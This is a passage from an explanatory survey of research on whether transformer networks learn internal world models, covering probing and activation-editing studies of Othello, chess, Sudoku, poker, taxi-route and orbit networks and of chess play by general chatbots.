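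A recent Sudoku experiment shows that probing for the wrong labels can miss a model in other games too. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer network on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, and it then solved 97.5% of new ones. Linear probes for the digit in each cell never got above 80% accuracy, but probes for whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or 3×3 box, which determines whether it may go in a cell, were perfect. Editing the activations to mark a digit as already present in a cell's row, column and box changed the network's top prediction in 99% of 300 tests. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has no model, because the researcher may have looked for the wrong facts.

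Nanda and colleagues also studied how Othello-GPT computes its representation of the board. Empty squares are the easiest part, since a square stays empty until it appears in the game record. A probe could identify them with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step, which combines information from earlier tokens. The activations also encode which discs the latest move flipped. With only eight layers, the network cannot update the board one move at a time over a game of up to 60 moves, so it must work out the effects of many moves in parallel. The study only partly explains how it does this.

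The board doesn't account for all of the network's predictions either. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does, and this becomes more common towards the end. A simpler method may be enough by then, because few empty squares are left and most of them are legal moves. Yet editing the board still worked in this part of the game, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits for predicting moves, and that the board is one of them. Others remain cautious about what such boards do, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes may make an internal model look sounder than it is.

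### Chess-GPT

Probes could read the board accurately from the Othello-GPT network trained on random games. In the network trained on tournament games, the best non-linear probe got 9.4% of the squares wrong. This was a serious limitation, because chatbots learn from what people write. Karvonen, in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, gives the example of computer code, which nobody can produce by picking at random from all possible programs. Karvonen suspected that the tournament network had seen too few games, and turned to chess because millions of human games are available.

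Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks on 16 million games from Lichess. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. Both received PGN one character at a time, without the rules or the players' ratings. PGN is harder to follow than the notation Toshniwal and colleagues used, because it usually gives only the square a piece moves to. To interpret Nf3, a reader has to know which knight can reach f3.

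The larger network played legal moves 99.8% of the time and the smaller one 99.6%. Against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest setting, which Karvonen estimates at about 1300 Elo, the larger network scored 64% and the smaller one 46%. Karvonen checked a random sample of 100 of their games and found that by the tenth turn every game differed from all those in the training data, so memorised games cannot explain the legal moves that followed.

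The probes classified each square as empty or as one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player, which makes 13 possibilities. Karvonen trained separate probes for White's turns and Black's, which amounts to labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours". The best linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network and 99.1% in the smaller one, compared with about 75% in untrained networks. On a board of 64 squares, that is about one wrong square in every four positions for the larger network and about 16 in every position for an untrained one. With the labels "white" and "black", accuracy was only 86%.

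To test whether the networks used this board, Karvonen removed pieces from it. For each of 5,000 positions, the procedure was:

1. Find a piece that the network is about to move, such as the pawn on c2.
2. Subtract the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, leaving the PGN unchanged.
3. Draw five new moves from the network and check whether they are legal on a board without that pawn.

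The edit raised the share of legal moves on the reduced board from 40.5% to 92.0% for the larger network and from 41.0% to 90.4% for the smaller one. Without the edit, the larger network made illegal moves mostly because it kept trying to move the missing piece.

The moves the network made after the edit suggest that the edit did more than discourage it from moving that piece. On the original board, the larger network's share of legal moves fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, so 14.6% of its moves were illegal there. Only 8.0% were illegal on the board without the piece. At least 6.6% of all the moves were therefore legal only with the piece removed. Karvonen gives the example of a queen moving to c2, the square from which the pawn had disappeared. An edit that only discouraged pawn moves would not have led the network to move its queen there.

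The intervention was still cruder than the ones on Othello-GPT. Deleting the c2 pawn also blurred the network's record of the other pawns, which may explain some of the remaining illegal moves. When Karvonen tried a range of intervention strengths for each position and kept the best, about 98% of moves were legal, but this is an upper bound because he chose each strength after seeing the result.

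### A model of the players as well as the board

Real games, unlike random ones, also reflect the players' skill, and a network can predict the next move better if it has some idea of how good the players are. Karvonen trained a probe on activations from turns 25 to 35 to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time for the larger network and 88.6% for the smaller one, against about 70% for untrained networks. A probe that estimated the exact rating was less impressive, with an average error of 150 points compared with 215 for an untrained network. Most of the games came from players within a narrow range of ratings, so even a poor guess was rarely far off.

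Karvonen then used this estimate to change how well the networks played. Karvonen averaged a network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players to get a "skill vector". Adding this vector to the network's activations should make it play better, and subtracting it should make it play worse. Each version played 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest setting, with a fixed limit on the engine's search. The table gives the networks' scores, counting a draw as half a win.

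| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

When games began from the normal starting position, adding the skill vector helped only a little. When they began after 20 random moves, it multiplied the larger network's score by 2.6. By the Elo formula, the random moves had lowered this network's rating by about 420 points relative to Stockfish, and the skill vector restored about 230 of them.

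Karvonen argues that random moves resemble weak play, so the network predicts more weak play. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. Changing the network's activations with the skill vector made it play much better from the same positions, so at least part of the collapse in unfamiliar positions was due to imitation of weak players. The vector did not fully restore the network's performance, which may be because the network models unfamiliar positions less accurately or just because the vector is imperfect.

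This result partly supports both sides of the dispute. The network represents the board internally and uses that representation to choose moves, which is more than Kreinin would expect. But it uses the representation to predict what people of a certain strength would play, as a model of discourse would. An ordinary user also couldn't have obtained the better play after a random opening, because it required changing the network's activations.

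### Poker and hidden cards

In chess and Othello, the list of moves determines the position. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so a good predictor needs a probability for each hand that an opponent might hold. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, call this set of probabilities a belief state. They show that the probability of any later event F is a weighted sum over it:

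P(F | history) = Σ b(s) v(s)

Here b(s) is the probability that the hidden situation is s, given everything seen so far, and v(s) is the probability of F in that situation. Suppose an opponent has a strong hand with probability 0.3 and a weak one with probability 0.7, and folds 5% of strong hands and 60% of weak ones. The probability of a fold is then 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.435. The formula describes what an ideal predictor could do, but a trained network may or may not contain such probabilities.

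Kamel and colleagues trained a network with 87 million parameters on more than two million computer-generated hands of Texas Hold'em. The simulated players bet according to their estimated chance of winning and a randomly chosen playing style. A non-linear probe identified the category of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy, and a linear one with about 80%. The data contained too few straights, flushes and other rare hands to test the probes on them. Another non-linear probe estimated a player's chance of winning given that player's cards and the visible ones. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated values, so they accounted for about a third of the variation.

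This is much weaker evidence than the Othello and chess results. The cards in the text determine the category of a hand, so a non-linear probe could have worked out part of the answer itself. Kamel and colleagues give no figures for an untrained network, which would reveal this. The chance of winning was also easier to recover from the early layers than from the later ones, where the network settles on its prediction. Kamel and colleagues suggest that the later layers keep only what the prediction needs. The study reports no intervention that would show whether the network uses its estimate, such as raising a player's apparent chance of winning and checking whether the network predicts more aggressive bets.

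### From game networks to chatbots

The Othello and chess experiments show that next-token prediction can teach a network more than which moves tend to follow which. But these networks were trained only on games and could use all their parameters for them, so the results don't establish that a chatbot has learned a model of the board.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of Othello-GPT's design on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour, and in another, trapped discs disappear. Each network learned both of its games almost as well as networks trained on one game alone, and it represented their boards in much the same way. When Chawla and colleagues edited a network's internal representation of the board in one game with a probe trained on the other, the edit worked nearly as well as with a probe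 trained on the same game. A second game therefore need not take up as much capacity as the first. But these games have the same board and vocabulary, which makes it much easier for a network to share representations between them than between chess and court rulings.

Yuan and Søgaard came closer to chatbots by using pretrained language models. So did an experiment that Karvonen briefly mentions, in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was trained further on equal parts web text and chess games. It learned to play chess and could still write plausible text. Karvonen does not report whether it had an internal representation of the board, and chess makes up a far smaller share of a general chatbot's training data.

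## How complete and reliable are the internal models that form this way?

The interventions on Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT show that a network can represent the board internally and use that representation to choose moves. They don't show how much of the game the internal model covers, or whether it stays accurate when play departs from the training data. A high rate of legal moves doesn't show this either, because a system with a badly flawed model, or no model at all, can also play mostly legal moves.

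### Predicting well without a model

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, demonstrate this with a simplified form of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, and four in a row has no effect. A record lists the columns chosen. A move is legal unless its column is full, so all that matters about a position is the number of discs in each column. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board. But if each column can hold 1,000 discs, the share of possible positions with no full column is

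(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993,

so the program's choice is certain to be legal in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network whose next-token predictions are exactly right in every position has recovered the rules completely. The Connect-4 program shows that being almost right guarantees very little. Their two tests therefore compare longer continuations. Suppose each column holds only three discs:

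- The records 1, 2 and 2, 1 lead to the same position, so the same continuations should be possible after both. The compression test checks this.
- The records 1, 1 and 1, 2 lead to different positions. All seven columns are open in both, so a test of the next move finds no difference. But two more discs fit into column 1 after 1, 2 and not after 1, 1. The distinction test checks whether a network's predictions reflect such differences.

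A continuation counts as possible if the network gives every token in it a probability above 1%. The random program allows every continuation after every sequence. It therefore passes the compression test perfectly but finds none of the true differences, so a network has to do well on both tests.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on taxi routes. Each route gives a starting intersection and a destination in Manhattan, then lists the turns between them as compass directions. The true map has 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from random routes.

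| Training routes | Legal turns | Intersection read correctly by a probe | Compression score | True differences found | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest in traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

All three networks had learned the map by the usual measures, legal turns and probe accuracy (the 100% for legal turns is rounded). The compression scores suggest otherwise, but the test is strict. It samples 30 continuations for each pair of routes and fails the pair if a single turn falls below the 1% threshold. If a continuation averages 25 turns, there are 750 checks per pair, and a network that was inconsistent on one turn in a thousand would fail about half the pairs. The 50% for random routes could therefore reflect rare inconsistencies.

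To see whether the inconsistencies mattered, Vafa and colleagues took 6,400 routes generated by the random-route network and had an algorithm build a street map from them, using real streets wherever it could. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers corrupted correct routes at the same rate, the algorithm produced a map much closer to the real one.

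A detour replaces the network's chosen turn with another legal one from which it can still reach the destination. Quanta Magazine's account of a collapse after 1% of the streets were blocked seems to refer to this experiment. When detours replaced 1% of turns, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and it didn't collapse until detours reached 10%. The random-route network still produced valid routes 74% of the time when detours replaced three-quarters of its turns.

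*World Modeling in Transformers*, a 2026 reply, looks inside the random-route network and finds a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. The paper separates three things that a network must do: represent the environment, track its own situation within it, and use both to make predictions. A network with an accurate map can still fail at the other two, so a garbled map drawn from its output doesn't prove that the internal one is garbled.

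The training method also affects how coherent a network's internal model is. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network on Manhattan routes to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. The network scored 71% on compression, the best result among the four training methods compared, and its reconstructed map was more accurate. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also improved compression by training networks on shortest routes to predict several tokens ahead. Some of the incoherence therefore comes from training a network to predict only one token at a time.

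### Do the models carry over to new tasks?

An internal model would be more useful if a network could apply it to tasks it was not trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. Kepler could predict their positions by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

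Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to output the strength of the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

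However, predicting the orbits didn't require calculating the force. Each simulated planet follows a fixed ellipse, and its own mass hardly affects its path, so its positions don't reveal its mass, which the force formula includes. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two force values from each test system, so the network only had to account for the change in distance. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the network failed again.

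In a broader test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose answers depended on the masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones. These results cast doubt on whether it contained even an orrery, let alone a simulator, on Andreas's scale.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure to assumptions missing from the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. In the later study, the network learned a Newtonian model when its design included spatial smoothness and stability and made it rely on recent observations. These assumptions are general and don't include the law of gravity. The original result therefore shows what one common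 design learned from orbits, and a modest change to that design could change the result.

The 2025 study also tested networks trained on Othello. Vafa and colleagues assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random, fine-tuned a network on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different move orders that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network used in Othello-GPT and most chatbots) scored 0.70 after training on Othello and 0.71 without it. The networks also tended to give the same answers for different boards with the same legal moves. When fine-tuned to output the whole board, they often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such a network often recovers only enough of the board to identify the legal moves.

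Yet Othello training helped considerably on more natural questions about the board. It raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% at telling which colour had more discs, and from 86% to 97% at telling whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half. A network can evidently reuse part of what it has learned about the board even if it doesn't treat identical boards the same way.

Both studies included small tests of chatbots. In 2024, GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about three people in three seats, but it passed the compression test on only 21% of incomplete ones. In 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly failed to fill in the forces on a planet from ten examples, though the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. Current models are much stronger, so these results are weak evidence of what they can do.

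### Many local rules

In an interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Karvonen and three others found that Othello-GPT computes the state of the board using many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. One rule is roughly: if the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "the opponent's". This goes wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers have to correct the error.

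Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal, such as a line of opposing discs ending in the player's own disc. Othello has 1,036 of these patterns, and neurons in three of the middle layers identified 75% of them almost perfectly. Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners, for example, are almost never legal early in the game. Karvonen and the others couldn't rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it doesn't.

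In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles. On this view, Othello-GPT's internal model falls short of an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, because its rules are specific to one board size and would be hard to adapt to a 10×10 board.

Readers who commented on the report interpreted it differently. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it has to compute much of the board in parallel. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also makes many local checks, one after another. If a computer made them all at once, they might look like unrelated rules too.

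The second interpretation fits the behavioural evidence better. Vafa and colleagues ran their 2024 tests on the original Othello-GPT networks. The network trained on random games, the kind that Karvonen and the others analysed, scored 98% for compression and found all the true differences between boards. It also completed at least 96% of its games legally, however often the researchers replaced its moves. A collection of local rules can therefore amount to a nearly complete model of the game. But it may have no rule that fits a situation training didn't cover, whereas a compact rule would extend to that situation automatically.

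### Chess positions chosen to cause errors

Researchers can deliberately search for such situations in chess networks. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks, each with 86 million parameters, using six sets of games and four training methods. Those trained on the larger sets played legal moves at least 99.7% of the time on new games. The researchers then had adversaries play White against each network. The strongest adversary used the network's probabilities for Black's reply to choose the legal move that made an illegal reply most likely.

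This adversary beat the next-token network trained on ten million random games in 97% of 1,000 attempts, and the one trained on 16 million Lichess games in about 39%. Each attempt began with an opening from the network's own training data. When the Lichess network started from random legal openings instead, the adversary's success rate rose to 67% after 20 moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60, counting each player's moves separately. Even an opponent that moved at random succeeded in 50% of games after the 60-move random openings, compared with 11% after openings from the training data.

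These figures include cases where the network wrongly predicted that the game was over, which account for more than half of the 97%. Illegal moves account for 44.5% of all attempts. The training sets contained no games longer than 150 moves, and many networks failed abruptly beyond that length. A sound model of chess would avoid both kinds of error.

Balogh and Jelasity also tried to distort the networks' internal boards by choosing moves that made a probe's reading as wrong as possible, with little success. When this did lead the Lichess network to make an illegal move, in 81% of cases the move was also illegal on the probe's board, so the network had predicted it even though its own activations contained information showing it was illegal. They conclude that in most of the networks the board has no causal role in the predictions. That seems to contradict Karvonen's interventions, in which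 removing a piece from the internal board changed the moves. But Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last layer, where almost no computation remains that could use it, so their result is weak evidence about what the board does in earlier layers.

### Tracking exact positions

A network may play an illegal move because it has lost track of the board or because it tracks the board but doesn't use that information properly. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, isolate the first problem by training networks to output the position. After each move, a network must give the contents of all 64 squares and 11 further labels for the rest of the FEN, including the two move counters. The position counts as correct only if all 75 labels are correct.

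Walker and Lyons compared a transformer, which processes the whole list of moves at each step, with three recurrent designs, which carry forward an internal state and update it with each move. All the networks learned from ten million human games on Lichess. The table gives the share of positions that the largest version of each network (35 to 43 million parameters) got exactly right.

| Network | Human games | Random games of the same lengths | Full-length random games |
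|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |
| SLiCE (recurrent) | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% |
| Mamba-3 (recurrent) | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% |
| Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% |

The networks were almost perfect on human games. They did equally well on positions absent from the training data, so memorisation doesn't explain their accuracy. But the transformer's error rate was about 65 times as high on random games of the same lengths. It tracked 99.6% of the human games without a mistake, compared with 76.6% of the random ones. Every individual move in the random games also occurred in training, so the errors came from unusual combinations of moves.

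Full-length random games last 328 moves on average, compared with 69 for human games. Much of the error on the random games came from counting moves. Leaving out the move counters raises Gated DeltaNet's accuracy from 61% to 87% and the transformer's from 73% to 81%.

In smaller networks, with about 8 million parameters, the recurrent designs got 97% to 99% of positions in human games right, compared with 74% for the transformer. This fits the idea that transformers have difficulty updating a board move by move. Making the transformer larger closed this gap on human games, but testing only on those games would have missed the remaining weaknesses.

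### Random games and expert games

In the Othello and Manhattan experiments, networks trained on random data formed much better internal models than those trained on expert data. When random moves replaced 10% of each network's own, the Othello network trained on tournament games completed 5% of games legally, while the one trained on random games completed 97%. The tournament network's compression score was zero.

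Records of expert chess games make it hard to tell an illegal move from a bad one. Strong players hardly ever leave a queen where a pawn can take it, and they never move a queen like a knight. Learning to distinguish bad moves from illegal ones does very little to improve a network's predictions of expert moves. In random games, every legal move is equally likely, so moves that never appear are usually illegal. Random play also reaches positions that experts avoid.

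The Othello researchers also had far fewer tournament games than random ones. The Manhattan results suggest that the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. The network trained on shortest routes in traffic had 14 times as much training text and 17 times as many parameters as the one trained on plain shortest routes, yet it did no better on compression or detours.

In Balogh and Jelasity's chess experiments, the next-token network trained on 500,000 expert games made an illegal move in 72% of attempts against an opponent that moved at random, compared with 61% for the one trained on the same number of random games. This gap is much smaller than in Othello, and random games are about 30% longer, so they provide more training. The 97% success rate against the network trained on ten million random games also shows that random data doesn't guarantee a sound model of chess.

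Some of the expert-trained networks' poor scores result from what they learned to predict. Two move orders that reach the same position may indicate players of different strength, as Karvonen's skill probe suggests. An ideal predictor of human moves should then make different predictions for each, which can count as an error in the compression test. The test with replaced moves is fairer because it requires only legal play.

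### What a partial model is good for

A flawed model can still be very useful for the tasks it covers. The shortest-route network found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections, which is enough for a driver if nothing goes wrong. Mitchell suggests that people also rely on a mix of abstract models and rules of thumb.

The reliability of such a model depends heavily on the circumstances. Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess network plays legal moves 99.85% of the time on ordinary games. If its errors were independent, it would get through 40 moves without an illegal one in about 94% of games (0.9985⁴⁰). Against the strongest adversary, it avoided illegal moves in about 61% of attempts from familiar openings and 14% of attempts after 60 random moves. The network could be used to generate plausible continuations of human games with little trouble, but it would be unreliable for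 checking whether moves are legal in unusual games.

A partial model is least useful when people want the model itself, not just its predictions. Vafa and colleagues give the example of scientists who train a network hoping to learn something new about the world. A network that predicts orbits well would be little help to a physicist looking for the law of gravity if every sample of its answers implied a different law.

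## Do specialised internal models form inside general language models?

The sceptics' argument is about networks trained on many subjects, but the networks trained on chess, Othello, taxi routes or orbits each covered one. Some general models play chess well enough, given only a list of moves, to suggest that they keep track of the board. Researchers have examined the internal workings of a few others.

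### A text model that played chess

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Slatton (2023) estimated its chess rating at about 1800 Elo, a good level for a club player. It beat the engine Stockfish at a setting Slatton rated 1700 and lost respectably at one rated 2000. Slatton had earlier tried GPT-4, a chat model, with long prompts that described the board, and it lost badly to an engine that looks only one move ahead.

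In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave a language model a PGN header naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, followed by the moves so far, and took the model's continuation as its next move. The model made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand, even though Carlini played dozens of games that reached positions nobody had ever put online.

*Debunking the Chessboard*, a blog post based on hundreds of games, reports less favourable results. It estimates the model's strength at about 1750 Elo and finds illegal moves in 16% of games. This is consistent with ChessBenchLLM's table, where 99.6% of the model's first attempts were legal. If errors were independent, that rate would lead to an illegal attempt within 40 moves in about 15% of games (1 − 0.996⁴⁰). The model therefore tracked the game well but not perfectly, much like the networks trained only on chess.

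The model was also still predicting text. Carlini started a game with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move. The model moved its own king out in reply, which is a terrible move but a common response among people who play the Bongcloud. In another game, a colleague of Carlini's castled on the king's side, which PGN writes as O-O. The model continued with "-O", which changed the colleague's move to O-O-O, castling on the queen's side.

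Carlini then tested the model on puzzles from real Lichess games. For each position, a program constructed a different sequence of legal moves that led to the same board, usually an absurd one in which players gave away their queens. The model solved half as many puzzles after these sequences as after the real games. Carlini suggests that the strange moves may have led the model to predict weak players' moves, or may have damaged its internal board. Karvonen used a skill vector to show that the first effect accounts for part of the problem in a small chess network. Nobody outside OpenAI can run that test on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because its activations are not public.

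### Why the chat models failed

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight had 13 language models play Stockfish at its lowest difficulty. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), Dynomight gave each model the same prompt, asking it to act as a grandmaster and choose the next move. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well.

Software limited the open models, whose weights anyone can download, to legal moves, according to a passage from Dynomight's post that a reader quotes on Hackaday. They still lost, so they were bad at choosing moves, whatever they knew about the position. The OpenAI models had up to ten attempts to find a legal move. If all ten failed, Dynomight picked a legal move at random.

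Rauno, in *Rauno's Shortform*, lists the four explanations that Dynomight considered:

- Large models learn chess in pretraining, and chat tuning then destroys the ability.
- OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games.
- Some network designs are better suited to chess.
- Different kinds of training data compete with each other.

Open models didn't play well even before chat tuning, which suggests that tuning isn't the whole explanation. Dynomight also found a much smaller gap between the tuned and untuned versions of open models than between OpenAI's. A commenter on Rauno's post objected that Dynomight had given the untuned models an instruction, when such models need a text to continue. The comparison may have underrated the untuned models as a result.

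Dynomight's next experiments changed the prompts. Willison (2024) reports in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that two changes made OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o almost as good at chess as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. One was to include three examples of a game record followed by a valid move. The other was to have the model repeat the whole game before adding its move.

Neither change could have taught GPT-4o much chess. Three examples contain very little information about the game, and repeating the list of moves adds no new information to the prompt. The repetition does give the network more steps of computation. It also puts an ordinary game record directly before the next move, which should make the network treat the text as a chess game rather than a conversation about chess, as a PGN header does. Most of the ability must already have been in the network, but an ordinary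 request did not elicit it.

Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, which helped. According to a summary of the same post by Best of AI (2024), none of these methods brought a chat model fully up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The summary also reports that Dynomight's final theory combines two of the explanations, that OpenAI's models saw more or better chess games than the open ones did and that the chat format hides part of what they learned.

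### Chess games that OpenAI selected

OpenAI had already disclosed, in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and only games by players rated 1800 or higher. This supports the first half of the theory. OpenAI has not said the same of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but a similar set of games would explain how well that model played.

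A rating threshold means that somebody chose these games, so the chess in GPT-4's training data was not just whatever happened to be on the web. Kreinin was wrong to assume that developers would make no effort on a game nobody needs a chatbot to play. It is not known how much chess the data included. A commenter on Rauno's post guesses that chess makes up 1% to 4% of the documents in OpenAI's training data, and a smaller share of the tokens because the records are short. Even 0.1% of the tokens would be 100 times the illustrative share of 1 in 100,000 used earlier.

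The selection also limits what the chess results show. They show that one network can write essays and play decent chess, so breadth is no barrier in itself. But they don't show that a network learns a domain just because people write about it. Chess players have left millions of complete game records in a standard notation, with nearly no illegal moves, and developers can sort these records by the players' strength. Few other subjects have comparable records. People often write about plumbing, for example, without recording the state of the pipes after each step of a repair.

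The rating threshold also affects the interpretation of Carlini's puzzles. Karvonen's networks had learned from players of every strength, so they had plenty of weak play to imitate. If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned mainly from strong players, it had less weak play to imitate, and an absurd game would be less familiar to it. A damaged internal board would then be a more likely explanation than it was for Karvonen's networks, though the training data could also have included weak games from elsewhere on the web. The threshold would not have excluded the Bongcloud, since Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, two of the world's best players, have played it against each other.

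### Pretrained language models on an Othello board

Researchers can examine the activations of open models. Besides counting illegal moves, Yuan and Søgaard tested whether their seven language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) had learned the layout of the Othello board. Each square is only a label in the training data, and nothing indicates that D3 is next to D4, so a network has to infer this from which moves occur together. Yuan and Søgaard matched up the representations of the squares with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples. They conclude that all seven models had learned the layout in much the same way.

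This extends the original Othello result from one small network to several language model designs, some with billions of parameters. It also shows that a network that already has general knowledge can still learn a model of a new domain. However, the layout never changes during a game, so learning it is easier than tracking who owns each disc. The experiment also trained each language model to play Othello on millions of games, whereas a chatbot without that training must have learned whatever it knows about Othello from its ordinary mix of text.

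### Places, dates and described situations

In the best-known probing work on general models, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024, summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026) applied linear probes to the activations of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The probes could recover the coordinates of cities and landmarks and the dates of historical figures and events, and they worked across different prompts.

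No text gives the distance between every pair of towns, as in "Lyon is 390 kilometres from Paris", so a consistent set of coordinates is more than a list of memorised sentences. On Andreas's scale, such a set is a map, which has no rule for what happens when something moves.

Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas had come closer to such a rule in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021). They gave short texts about changing situations to BART and T5, two language models pretrained on general text. Some texts gave instructions for moving coloured liquids between beakers. In others, a player walked around a text adventure, opening doors and picking things up. Linear probes could recover much of the current situation, such as whether a beaker was now empty, even when the text had stated only the beaker's original contents and what had since happened to it.

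They also edited the activations so that the models would treat a full beaker as empty. The models then tended to write instructions that made sense for an empty beaker. This is the same kind of evidence as the edits to Othello-GPT's board, but it comes from models that had first learned from ordinary language. However, the probes made many mistakes, the situations involved only a few objects, and the main experiments trained the models further on these texts. The study shows that general language models can track simple described situations, but tracking 32 chess pieces over 40 moves is much harder.

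### A chess board in an untuned chatbot

The direct evidence for chess comes largely from *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (Modenbach, 2026), a paper mainly about how a model's choice between two likely tokens relates to its internal state. To study this, Modenbach needed to read the chess position from the internal states of two open chatbots, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, without training them further on chess.

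Modenbach trained 737 linear probes, each of which answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the player to move has a knight on f3. The positions came from random legal games and were selected so that the answer to each question was "yes" about half the time, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Probe accuracy | Qwen2.5-32B | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst probe | 82.5% | 76.0% |
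| Median probe | 96.6% | 88.7% |
| Best probe | 100% | 98.9% |

These results strongly suggest that a general chatbot contains some information about the board, but the board recovered from it is far from accurate. In a real position, at most 32 of the 737 correct answers are "yes". If the Qwen probes gave false positives on 3.4% of the others, they would show about 24 pieces that weren't there. Stricter thresholds would remove most of these errors but would also make the probes miss some real pieces. Karvonen's probes of a much smaller chess network made about one error in every four positions.

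Modenbach gives no scores for an untrained network. That comparison would matter because a probe for a knight on f3 could do fairly well by detecting traces of the text "Nf3" in the activations. The worst Qwen probe was for the player's own bishop on f1, where one of White's bishops starts. A game record contains no move for a bishop that has stayed there, so a probe that relied on traces of the text would do poorly on it.

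An example in the paper suggests the same weakness. A chatbot received the record of a strange chess game, with instructions to think step by step and find White's best move. It began by listing 22 pieces, 13 of them in the right place. Replaying the game shows that 27 pieces remained on the board. The chatbot put one white knight on both b7 and d6, and one black bishop on both e4 and f5, because all four squares appeared in the record. It omitted or misplaced all 12 pieces that had never moved, including White's queen.

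This list reads more like a summary of the text than a description of a board. The chatbot then recommended moving White's pawn from b4 to b5, which was legal in the real position but not in the listed one, where a black pawn occupied b5. One legal move proves little, but the mismatch shows that a chatbot's written account of a position is a poor guide to what determines its moves.

*ChessArena* (2025) found the same difficulty in a larger test. Models that did not write out their reasoning were almost entirely unable to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. So even when a probe can partly read the board from a model's activations, that internal board may be of no use to someone who asks the model where the pieces are.

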